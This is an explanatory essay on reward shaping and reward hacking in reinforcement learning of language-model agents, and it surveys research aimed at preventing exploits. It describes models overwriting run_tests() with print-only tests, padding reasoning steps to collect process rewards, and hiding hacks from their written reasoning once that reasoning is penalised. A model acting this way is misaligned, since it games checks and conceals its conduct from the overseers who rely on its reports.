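Suppose a policy can take one of two paths from its starting state s₀, and γ is 0.9. The honest path passes through states h₁ and h₂ and gives a reward of 1 on its third step, for a return of 0.81. The exploit gives a reward of 1 on its second step, for a return of 0.9. The developer assigns a potential of 0.5 to h₁, 0.8 to h₂, and zero to every other state.

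| Step on the honest path | Training reward | Shaping term | Total | Total after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to h₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| h₁ to h₂ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.198 |
| h₂ to the end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.162 |

The first step of the honest path now gives a reward of 0.45, while the first step of the exploit still gives none. But the discounted shaping terms sum to zero (0.45 + 0.198 − 0.648), so the honest path still returns 0.81, which is less than the exploit's 0.9.

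Now suppose the developer drops the last shaping term, perhaps because it seems odd to penalize the policy for finishing. The honest path then returns 1.458 and easily beats the exploit, because the last term would have subtracted 0.648. This change works because the theorem no longer applies.

The guarantee keeps whichever policy the training reward ranks first, even if that policy is an exploit. If an exploit earns more reward than the honest solution, the developer has to change the ranking to remove it, which means giving up the guarantee. In this example, a net bonus of slightly more than 0.09 for the honest path would be enough. Adding that bonus creates a new training reward, which can have its own exploits.

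Shaping that keeps the best policy the same is therefore likely to have a lasting effect only if the exploit earns no more reward than the honest solution.

The choice of potential also matters more than one might expect from the theorem. A standard recommendation is to approximate V*(s), the best return that any policy can get from state s. Klassen notes that with this potential every optimal value becomes zero, which makes learning easy. But V* is based on the training reward, which in the example includes the reward for the exploit. V* is 0.9 at both s₀ and h₁, and 1 at the exploit's middle state. The first honest step therefore gets a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, while the first exploit step gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, so this potential would steer the policy toward the exploit.

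Building a potential that favours the honest solution requires knowing how to do the task. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals. In one of their test problems, an agent has to collect four flags in order before going to a goal, and the potential uses the number of flags collected to estimate how much of the route remains. For a coding agent, the equivalent of the flags would be the stages that honest work has to pass through.

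### Why shaping can speed up learning at all

If shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, it's not obvious how it could help. The answer depends on the learning algorithm. Older methods such as Q-learning keep a table of *Q-values*, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

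Here r is the reward for that step and α is the learning rate. The update uses the immediate reward, so a shaping term affects the table as soon as the policy takes the step.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in its table. These starting values contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the second learner's update, which equals the first learner's shaping reward. If both learners have the same experiences, their Q-values therefore change by the same amounts. Because the added Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, both learners choose actions with the same probabilities under any rule that depends only on differences between Q-values. This includes the usual rules, such as *ε-greedy*, which takes the action with the highest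 Q-value except for a random one with probability ε.

Shaping therefore works like initial guesses that learning later overwrites. In the two-path example, suppose all Q-values start at zero, α is 1 and ε is 0.1. One trip along the honest path gives its first step a value of 0.45, so the learner prefers it, and two more trips raise the value to 0.81. Meanwhile, about 5% of rollouts take the exploit at random. In the first of these, the learner finds that the exploit's last step gives a reward of 1, and the second gives the exploit's first step a value of 0.9. The learner would therefore start to prefer the exploit after about 40 rollouts on average. This would take much longer if the exploit required a long series of unlikely actions.

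Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, define a "myopic exploration gap", which measures how readily random deviations from the current policy reveal a better one. When the learner uses a table, the gap depends only on the returns of policies and on how often exploration visits each state and action. Shaping leaves both unchanged for a given set of Q-values, so it does not in itself make ε-greedy exploration more effective.

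Their example is a binary tree with H levels, where one leaf pays 1. If the learner currently prefers the wrong turn at every point on the path, it reaches that leaf with probability (ε/2)^(H−1). With 11 levels and ε = 0.1, that is about one rollout in ten trillion. A potential-based version of the reward pays +1 for the first correct turn and −1 for leaving the path later. Two learners with this shaped reward can still have very different results:

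- If Q-values start at 0, the learner takes the +1, tries wrong turns, finds that they cost 1 and abandons them. The number of episodes it needs grows only in proportion to H/ε.
- If Q-values start at −1, a wrong turn looks no worse than an untried one. The learner needs at least 2^(H−2) episodes, or 512 for 11 levels.

The speed-up therefore comes from initial values that are optimistic compared with the shaped rewards. Dann and colleagues also consider a reward of 1/H for every correct turn. This makes exploration more effective because a policy that stays on the path for one more turn now earns a higher return. The reward isn't potential-based, since a policy that leaves the path keeps what it has earned. The best policy in the tree still stays the same, and the converse of the theorem allows such exceptions.

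Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* how sensitive learning is to the initial Q-values. On a 25-by-25 grid, they gave the agent perfect guidance by using V* as the potential. Learning was fast when Q-values started at 0 but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. The first update to a Q-value raises it only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init, where Q_init is the starting value shared by all Q-values. A badly chosen Q_init can therefore cause updates to lower the values of good steps or raise those of bad ones, even with perfect guidance.

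It can be hard to control the initial values of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b / (γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where r is the ordinary reward per step. This adds b to every shaped reward in the middle of a rollout and leaves the order of the states alone. On a grid that paid only at the goal, only the runs with the matching shift learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The idea carried over to neural networks on two standard control problems. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, the predicted shift of b = 1 gave the best policies. On Cart Pole, where the policy earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, shifts of zero or below helped and positive shifts ruined performance.

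The shift can also create a temporary exploit. End states must keep a potential of zero, so the shift doesn't apply to them. With γ = 0.95, a reward of −1 per step and initial values of zero, b is 1 and every other potential falls by 20. Ending a rollout anywhere then gives 20 more reward. On the grid with these rewards, some runs kept returning to a place where an earlier rollout had run out of time. In theory they would have recovered eventually, but they didn't within the training budget. The theorem is about the best policy, which a run of limited length may never reach.

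### Conditions that break the guarantee

The proof works only if the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example where it doesn't, and shaping changes the best policy. The agent chooses between two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the best policy enters the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

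Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in rollouts that pass through it. The rule also applies to rollouts that hit a step limit, which are easy to overlook, such as when a language-model agent runs out of tokens. If the code skips the final correction in those rollouts, the agent can gain reward by reaching a high-potential state and stalling.

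The discount in the shaping term also has to match the one in the return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition along with the requirement that the potential be zero at the end of the episode. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping term. In the two-path example, the shaping terms would then be 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. After the return's own discounting they sum to 0.122, so the honest path returns 0.932 and beats the exploit. The error happens to help here, but in general it adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s) for each step that the policy spends in state s, which encourages the policy to stay where the potential is high.

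A developer can catch both errors by logging the discounted sum of the shaping terms for each finished rollout. For rollouts that start in the same state, this sum should always be −Φ(s₀), and any variation means the guarantee has failed.

A developer may also have advice that isn't a potential, such as "reward moves to the right". In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential over states and actions, learned during training. Differences in this potential should reproduce the advice. They believed that the optimal policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

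In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof. Shaping shifts the value of each action by the current potential, but the proof used the initial one. The current potential differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. On a two-by-two grid with advice that pointed away from the goal, the method never settled on the shortest route, even with much more exploration. Correcting the error restored the guarantee but removed the method's benefit, because good advice then slowed learning.

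Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. It adds the learned advice directly to the Q-values when the learner chooses an action, with a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and on Cart Pole, and the learner recovered from bad advice on the small grid. However, the researchers tuned the fading rate to each case. On the small grid, the best setting faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, and a developer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell in advance which rate to use. Once the advice has faded out, an exploit that earns more reward than the honest solution also regains its full advantage.

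Rewards written by language models raise the same issue, because most systems that generate them don't enforce the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards aren't guaranteed to keep the best policy the same, since even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which rollouts score higher, and repeated bonuses can favour rollouts that delay finishing. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has the language model supply a potential instead, and argues that any system using such feedback should either do the same or justify the departure. That is sensible if the training reward is sound, but if it has a known exploit that scores higher than the honest solution, the need to remove the exploit justifies the departure.

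### Why the shaping cancels out for language models

With γ at 1, as is usual for language models, and a potential of zero for the finished response, the shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. This adds the same constant c to the score of every rollout for that prompt, and the constant cancels when group-relative training subtracts the mean:

(Rᵢ + c) − mean(R + c) = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The standard deviation doesn't change either. The shaping disappears from the update, so it can't speed up learning or make the honest solution come first. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a matching result for systems built around a fixed language model, where the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant.

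A non-zero potential at the end has an effect, but it removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a shaping reward from a model that scores reasoning quality. Under group-relative training, the shaping rewards sum to a bonus for the finished response. The paper claims that the optimal policy stays the same, but the finished response keeps a non-zero potential, which violates Grześ's condition. Such a bonus can change which of two responses scores higher.

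For language models, the label "potential-based" means very little without the condition on the final state. The state includes the whole text so far, so there is only one way to reach it. A developer can therefore take any scheme of bonuses and define Φ(s) as the sum of the bonuses given on the way to s. With γ = 1, each bonus is then a difference of potentials, so every scheme has the right form. The safe schemes are the ones that also subtract all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode.

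Shaping can make a difference only if training gives separate credit to individual steps. Take the two-path example again with γ = 1, and suppose an honest attempt gets as far as h₂ and then fails. Three ways of assigning credit treat it very differently:

| Credit for each step | s₀ to h₁ | h₁ to h₂ | h₂ to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward of the rollout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewards from this step onwards | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
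| Reward for this step alone | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

The second rule subtracts Φ(s) from the credit of whichever action the policy takes in state s. On average, this doesn't change what the policy learns, because the action probabilities always sum to one and a subtraction that is the same for every action averages out of the update. It does reduce the noise that luck adds to the update. If the true chance of success from h₂ is 0.8, successes there get +0.2 and failures get −0.8, which average to zero.

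Some training methods use a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. When these methods calculate credit from the critic's estimates, adding shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the critic. This is the counterpart of Wiewiora's result, and it means that a good potential helps until the critic has learned the same information. Group-relative training has no critic, so it doesn't get this benefit.

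Only the third rule rewards progress in a failed attempt, and to do so it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The last step receives the whole penalty for the failure, while the earlier steps keep their credit. A policy trained this way learns to reach states with high potential, whether or not they lead to success.

Plain group-relative training already provides some credit of this kind. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that when several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, GRPO in effect scores that shared text by the average result of the rollouts that contain it. But these scores come from the final rewards, so training can reinforce the first steps of an exploit just as it does those of an honest solution.

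### Recent attempts with language-model agents

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, turn differences in potential into credit for single steps. They train agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, where the same situation often recurs across the rollouts of a group. The potential of a situation is the average return of the rollouts that passed through it. An action gets credit for raising the potential, relative to the other actions that rollouts took in the same situation. In one task, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Two rollouts fail, but one of them opened the cabinet before failing, and the method gives that useful step more credit than the wasted moves. They report strong results against other group-based methods, but say their method lacks potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

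Their potential has the same flaw as V* for reaching honest solutions first, because it comes from rewards the policy has already received. If the only successful rollouts in a group are exploits, situations leading to those exploits get the highest potentials. If every rollout has failed and failures get zero reward, all the potentials are zero and give no guidance.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, build their potential from knowledge of the task instead. They generate long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database, from a complete hidden solution. A scorer can therefore compare the agent's files with the correct intermediate results after every turn. The potential Φ runs from 0 to 1, and a stage counts only as far as the stages it depends on are complete. The reward for a rollout is

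R = (1 if it passes the final check, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final files)

The second term is what remains after the step-by-step differences cancel. Hu and colleagues keep it on purpose, knowing it changes the objective.

Their reason is that groups without a single success, which provide no signal under a pass-or-fail reward, are common on hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight rollouts have no success, and if it solves the task 1% of the time, 92% have none. In one group on the database task, two rollouts submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one finished the database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward would have given all eight a zero, but the progress term ranks them.

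The trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 28% of the tasks in a difficult computing and mathematics benchmark at least once in five attempts, 65% more tasks than its starting model. Both the new training tasks and the new reward contributed to that gain.

With the extra term, a rollout that passes earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no single failure can earn more than a success. But a policy that passes less often can still earn more on average, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that always completes 90% of the work and never passes averages 0.225, while one that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages about 0.19, so training would favour the policy that never passes. The progress scorer is also a new target for exploits. Hu and colleagues accept a task only if 14 attempts to game the scorer all earn zero, and they keep the scorer's code separate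 from that of the final check so that the two don't share a defect.

That separation could help against exploits of the final check. An agent that fooled the check without doing any of the work would earn 1, while an honest success earns 1.25. This is the two-path example with the last shaping term left out, and omitting that term gives the honest solution a lasting advantage instead of a tie. But if failed honest attempts earned no progress credit, honest work would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to beat an exploit that always works. On tasks that the policy solves only 5% of the time, the exploit would still earn far more on average.

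## Testing a shaping reward for exploits of its own

A bonus that raises the reward for the honest solution can itself be exploited. If the policy can get more reward by collecting the bonus without finishing the task than by finishing it, reaching the honest solution first only delays the problem. A developer can often find such exploits before the main run, because many follow patterns researchers have known since the 1990s.

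### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first reward function rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward again each time it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

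Ng and colleagues, who proved the shaping theorem, passed on a similar anecdote from robot soccer. A robot earned a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The training reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

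DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This description is slightly loose because OpenAI didn't add the targets to the game, but a reward affects training the same way no matter who wrote it. The bicycle, the robot and the boat could all earn the same reward again without getting closer to what the designer wanted.

### Paying for each step of reasoning

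A language model can also collect repeated rewards if training rewards it for intermediate steps. A *process reward model* is a second network that scores each step of a written solution, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. These scores can give useful feedback on long solutions that fail. But if training adds them up, the language model may get more reward simply by writing more steps.

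Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems. Apart from a term that keeps the policy close to the starting model, the reward was

α · (sum of the step scores) + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

where α sets the weight of the step scores. The solutions grew much longer, and the model ended up less accurate than one trained on final answers alone.

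In one rollout, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which earned between 0.93 and 0.98 each although they contained no mathematics. Later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" still earned 0.12 and 0.13. The rollout's return was 146.42. If step scores and correct answers have equal weight, nine steps at 0.12 are worth more than a correct answer.

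Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. *Clip* replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score below η get a negative reward and all others get zero. *Delta* uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. These differences mostly cancel when summed, as in potential-based shaping, so extra steps no longer raise the total without limit. Both repairs stabilised training on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. However, Clip creates the opposite incentive, to use very few steps, because a step can lower the total reward but never raise it.

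Averaging the step scores doesn't remove the problem either. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many tiny steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. If two of a solution's ten steps are wrong, its average is 0.8. Splitting each correct step into three gives 24 correct steps out of 26, which raises the average to 0.92 without fixing either mistake. Under another rule that divided by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored 1 out of 1. In a third exploit, the model appended a different problem to its answer, and the reward model scored that problem instead. Training rewards were perfect while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

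The more fundamental change in 2025 was to stop adding up the step scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) scores a solution by its worst step instead. In its example, a nine-step solution starts with three steps of planning and then makes mistakes in the calculation. When each step is credited with the sum of the scores from that point on, the planning steps get +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six calculation steps get negative credit. A model trained this way learns to plan and never calculate. When the solution is scored by its worst step, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most negative credit.

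In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the worst step's score matched the results of verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps. Mixing in 10% verifiable rewards reduced the hacking further and produced their best model. Some models still answered in one step or none at all. The final check also wrongly accepted some long, repetitive answers, which could make training collapse within five updates.

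Some step-level exploits appear only late in a run. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge answers by writing critiques, and rewarded it for matching human ones. When the reward counted how many human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also accounted for irrelevant critiques worked for a while. Later in training, the model began to repeat critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the scorer to check for repetition first.

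Each of these repairs blocks one way of collecting the reward, but other ways often remain. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that outcome rewards can beat step-level ones in reinforcement learning, even though step-level scores are often better for choosing among finished answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. A developer who can check final answers therefore needs a good reason to use a step-level reward, such as a task on which almost every rollout fails.

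### Penalties can teach concealment

A penalty is also a shaping reward, and a policy can avoid it without giving up the behaviour it was meant to discourage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

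During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track real hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

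A simple example shows why the concealment increased reward. Suppose passing the tests gives a reward of 1, honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and reasoning that mentions an exploit is penalized by 0.7.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exploit that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0.3 |
| Exploit that the reasoning does not mention | 1 | 1 |

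The penalty makes the openly discussed exploit earn less than honest work, as a designer would want. But the silent exploit still earns more than either, and a larger penalty would not change that. The penalty also makes the remaining exploits harder to find, because the reasoning was one place to look for them.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that whether a penalty on reasoning has this effect depends on whether it conflicts with the reasoning that the task reward encourages. In a task that required the model to keep track of coin flips, a length penalty that conflicted with this tracking led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Penalties that were unrelated to the task reward, or that pushed in the same direction, left the reasoning readable. A penalty for mentioning exploits clearly conflicts with the task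 reward as long as the exploit still earns reward.

Prime Intellect's penalty for using the letter "v" backfired differently, by making it harder for the model to improve at the honest task. A developer should therefore compare training runs with and without a penalty, and measure exploits with a method that doesn't depend on what the penalty punishes.

### Checks to run before training

**Adding up the reward around loops.** Klassen's slides contain a small version of the bicycle problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move along the row. The table compares this bonus with a version that also subtracts 3 for each backward move.

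| Behaviour | No shaping | Bonus for moving forward | Bonus, plus a charge for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One loop (forward and back) | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With only the bonus, every loop adds 1 to the return, so the agent can always do better by delaying the finish. Adding the charge makes the shaping rewards around the loop sum to zero, so looping again affects the return just as it did under the original reward. The bonus and charge together are differences in a potential that rises from 0 to 9 along the row, so the theorem applies.

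Conversely, if a shaping reward sums to zero around every loop, it must be potential-based, provided there is no discounting and the agent can always get back to its starting state. Any two routes from the start to the same state must collect the same total shaping reward, because each forms a loop with the same way back and both loops sum to zero. That total is the state's potential. With γ below 1, the discounted sum around a loop of n steps that starts at s should be −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s) instead of zero.

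A loop whose shaping rewards have a positive sum isn't always worth exploiting. In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 1 for moving back would be enough to deter looping, because the task's own rewards total −2 per loop. Discounting can also make the loop less attractive than finishing. With only the bonus, finishing is the best policy when γ is below about 0.995, because the reward of 100 arrives early and the loop's reward accumulates slowly. Above that value, the best policy never finishes. A designer who finds a positive loop should therefore add the task's own rewards to the sum and use the γ of the planned run.

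For a small set of states, a graph algorithm such as Bellman–Ford can search for loops that earn a net positive shaping reward. A language model never returns to the same state, so the equivalent of a loop is a series of actions that leaves the task unchanged. For example, a coding agent that earns a bonus for each failing test it repairs could break a test and repair it again. Similarly, a reasoning model can add a step that contributes nothing to the solution.

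Gao and colleagues checked for this without any training. They altered correct solutions by adding nonsense steps to the end, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence, then compared the scores with those of the originals. Summed step rewards, with or without a length penalty, strongly favoured the solutions with nonsense or repeated steps. Normalising for length failed when the last sentence was repeated enough times. Any developer with a few correct solutions can run this test on a proposed reward.

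One test compares the reward for finishing with the most that a policy could earn from shaping alone over a whole rollout. Hu and colleagues' progress term passes this test for single rollouts. Summed step scores fail it badly, because the model can keep adding steps until it reaches the length limit.

The comparison should also account for the policy's current success rate, because small bonuses can outweigh a reward that the policy rarely earns. This matters most on hard tasks, where shaping is most tempting.

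**A shaping reward can lead the agent to stay in a state instead of finishing the task.** A reward of b on every step is worth b / (1 − γ) if the agent can keep collecting it forever. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 10, which could easily exceed the reward for finishing. To find such states, the designer can start rollouts from many states, leave the agent idle or make it repeat one action, and see where the total reward keeps growing. If every step carries a penalty instead, the agent may learn to end the rollout quickly, even by failing.

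**Training briefly on the shaping reward alone** should reveal problems sooner, because the task reward no longer discourages exploits. With potential-based shaping, the shaping return shouldn't rise steadily. With a deliberate bonus, the designer should look at what the policy does. It is a good sign if the policy reaches the early stages of honest work, and a bad sign if its score keeps rising without further progress on the task.

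Some exploits found this way won't matter once the task reward is restored, so the developer still needs to compare returns. Finding no exploit is weaker evidence than finding one, because the test may be too short. The summed rewards that Cheng and colleagues tested would have failed within a few steps, but the repeated critiques appeared only after a long run. The developer should therefore log the shaping reward and the task reward separately during the main run. If the shaping reward rises while the task reward falls, the policy has probably found an exploit.

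### Why shaping without the guarantee often works

Robotics engineers routinely use shaping rewards that aren't potential-based, and their robots learn to walk and run. If the risk were as serious as the old cases suggest, we might expect these projects to fail much more often.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tested direct and potential-based shaping on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The robot had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate, and the policy controlled ten leg joints. The baseline rewarded following the commands and penalised falls, jerky movements and excessive force. The shaping added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot earned these rewards on every step for being in a good posture.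 In the potential-based version, it earned them only for improving its posture and lost them when its posture got worse.

The researchers tuned the weights for each of the three rewards and trained ten policies with each. They compared the policies on the baseline reward alone, so a policy couldn't look better just by collecting shaping rewards. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. Potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, while direct shaping scored slightly below the baseline. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potential-based shaping, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. With only ten runs per reward, a twofold difference in variance could easily be due to chance.

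Both kinds of shaping also improved how the robot ran. Without shaping, policies tended to turn the legs inward, probably because this helped the robot avoid falling early in training. The posture persisted even though it seemed to hurt fast turns, during which the robot often fell. Of the three versions, the one with direct shaping followed the commanded speed most closely. So the engineers' reply is right when the weights are well tuned.

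The difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time to the baseline and varied its weight between a tenth and ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping gave fairly consistent results across this range. When direct shaping had a large weight, the policy pursued the shaping reward at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso harmed running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

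The reward weights help explain this. Following the commands perfectly earns 15 per step. In the direct version, perfect posture earns up to 11 more at the tuned weights, including 5 for an upright torso. At ten times the weight, the upright torso alone earns up to 50 per step, more than three times as much as following the commands perfectly. A check for states worth staying in would find this exploit.

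The potential-based shaping in these experiments had a small flaw. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term because including it made learning unstable, but they kept γ = 0.99 for the return, so the robot still earned a reward for good posture equal to 1% of the potential. The tuned weight on each potential was 1, so the leftover reward for an upright torso was at most 0.01 per step, compared with 5 in the direct version. They had technically given up the guarantee, but the remaining incentive was too weak to matter much. A developer can judge another imperfect shaping reward by calculating how much of it fails to cancel.

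The success of direct shaping in robotics may not carry over to language models. The humanoid received task reward on every step, so standing still in a perfect posture meant forgoing a large, steady reward. A coding agent often receives no reward until the end, and on hard problems it may rarely receive any, so even a small bonus can dominate its total reward. The roboticists could also see that their robot's legs turned inward. A padded solution may be just as obvious to someone who reads it, but a silent exploit in a long coding session is much easier to miss.

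## Choosing and ordering the training tasks

A developer can also change the tasks instead of the reward. If the policy first trains on problems it can solve honestly, honest solutions should be common before it trains on problems it can only pass by cheating. A curriculum adds no bonus for the policy to collect, and developers have to select tasks anyway. But in the largest experiment on the question, the most natural order, from easy to hard, made the exploit appear earlier.

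### An exploit that fails, fades and returns

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion), on medium and hard LeetCode problems. As in *Steering RL Training*, the models could overwrite run_tests(), although no prompt told them to. Code that compiled earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and went through three phases:

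- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many rollouts rewrite the tests from the very first step, but most of these attempts fail. The new tests contain real checks, which the model's own code can't pass.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** Rewriting becomes less common. The models try to solve the problems and mostly don't succeed.
- **From about step 25.** Rewriting returns in a form that works. The new tests only print something, so any code passes, and this exploit soon dominates.

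The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. About 15 steps of mostly honest work did not protect either of them.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what passing output looks like, which made the second wave of cheating more effective. A simpler explanation is that there were two exploits all along. Training would have suppressed the common one because it rarely got any reward, while the rare one worked whenever the policy sampled it. The softmax model predicts that a rare behaviour can return in this way if it gets more reward than the rest.

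Honest attempts earned little reward. After training without the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of held-out LeetCode problems. At that success rate, an honest attempt earns at most about 0.5 + 3 × 0.152 = 0.96 on average, while a working rewrite earns 3.5.

Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems to test whether the exploit had returned because honest reward was scarce. Phi-4-mini kept solving these problems honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did.

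They then kept the easier problems but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, trying caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made the exploit take over sooner. This is better evidence than the switch to easier problems, because the cap changed neither the problems nor the loophole. It also shows that Phi-4-mini could still cheat, but that honest solutions outcompeted the exploit as long as training reinforced enough of them.

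Wu and Tang also tried a direct remedy, Advantage Modification. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguishes sentences about taking shortcuts from similar sentences about doing the work properly. They then cut the reward of rollouts that scored above their group's average on that direction. Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% of answers for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the held-out problems honestly, compared with 1.2% after training without the remedy.

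### Why hard tasks favour the exploit

The way GRPO calculates advantages makes scarce honest reward more dangerous. When rewards are 1 or 0 and a share s of a group passes, every rollout that passes gets an advantage of

√((1 − s) / s)

A success therefore counts for more when successes are rare. That helps on hard problems if the success is honest, but an exploit gets the same boost. Each group in the table has 16 rollouts, one of which is an exploit.

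| Honest solutions | Failures | Advantage of the exploit | Combined advantage of the honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.08 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 15 | 3.87 | 0 |

On a problem that no honest attempt solves, the exploit gets more than four times the advantage it gets on a problem that half the attempts solve, and training has no honest solution to reinforce. Training on a problem that every honest attempt solves changes nothing, because the whole group gets the same score. Training reinforces honest solutions most strongly on problems that the policy solves about half the time. This agrees with Prime Intellect's experiments, in which the planted word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved.

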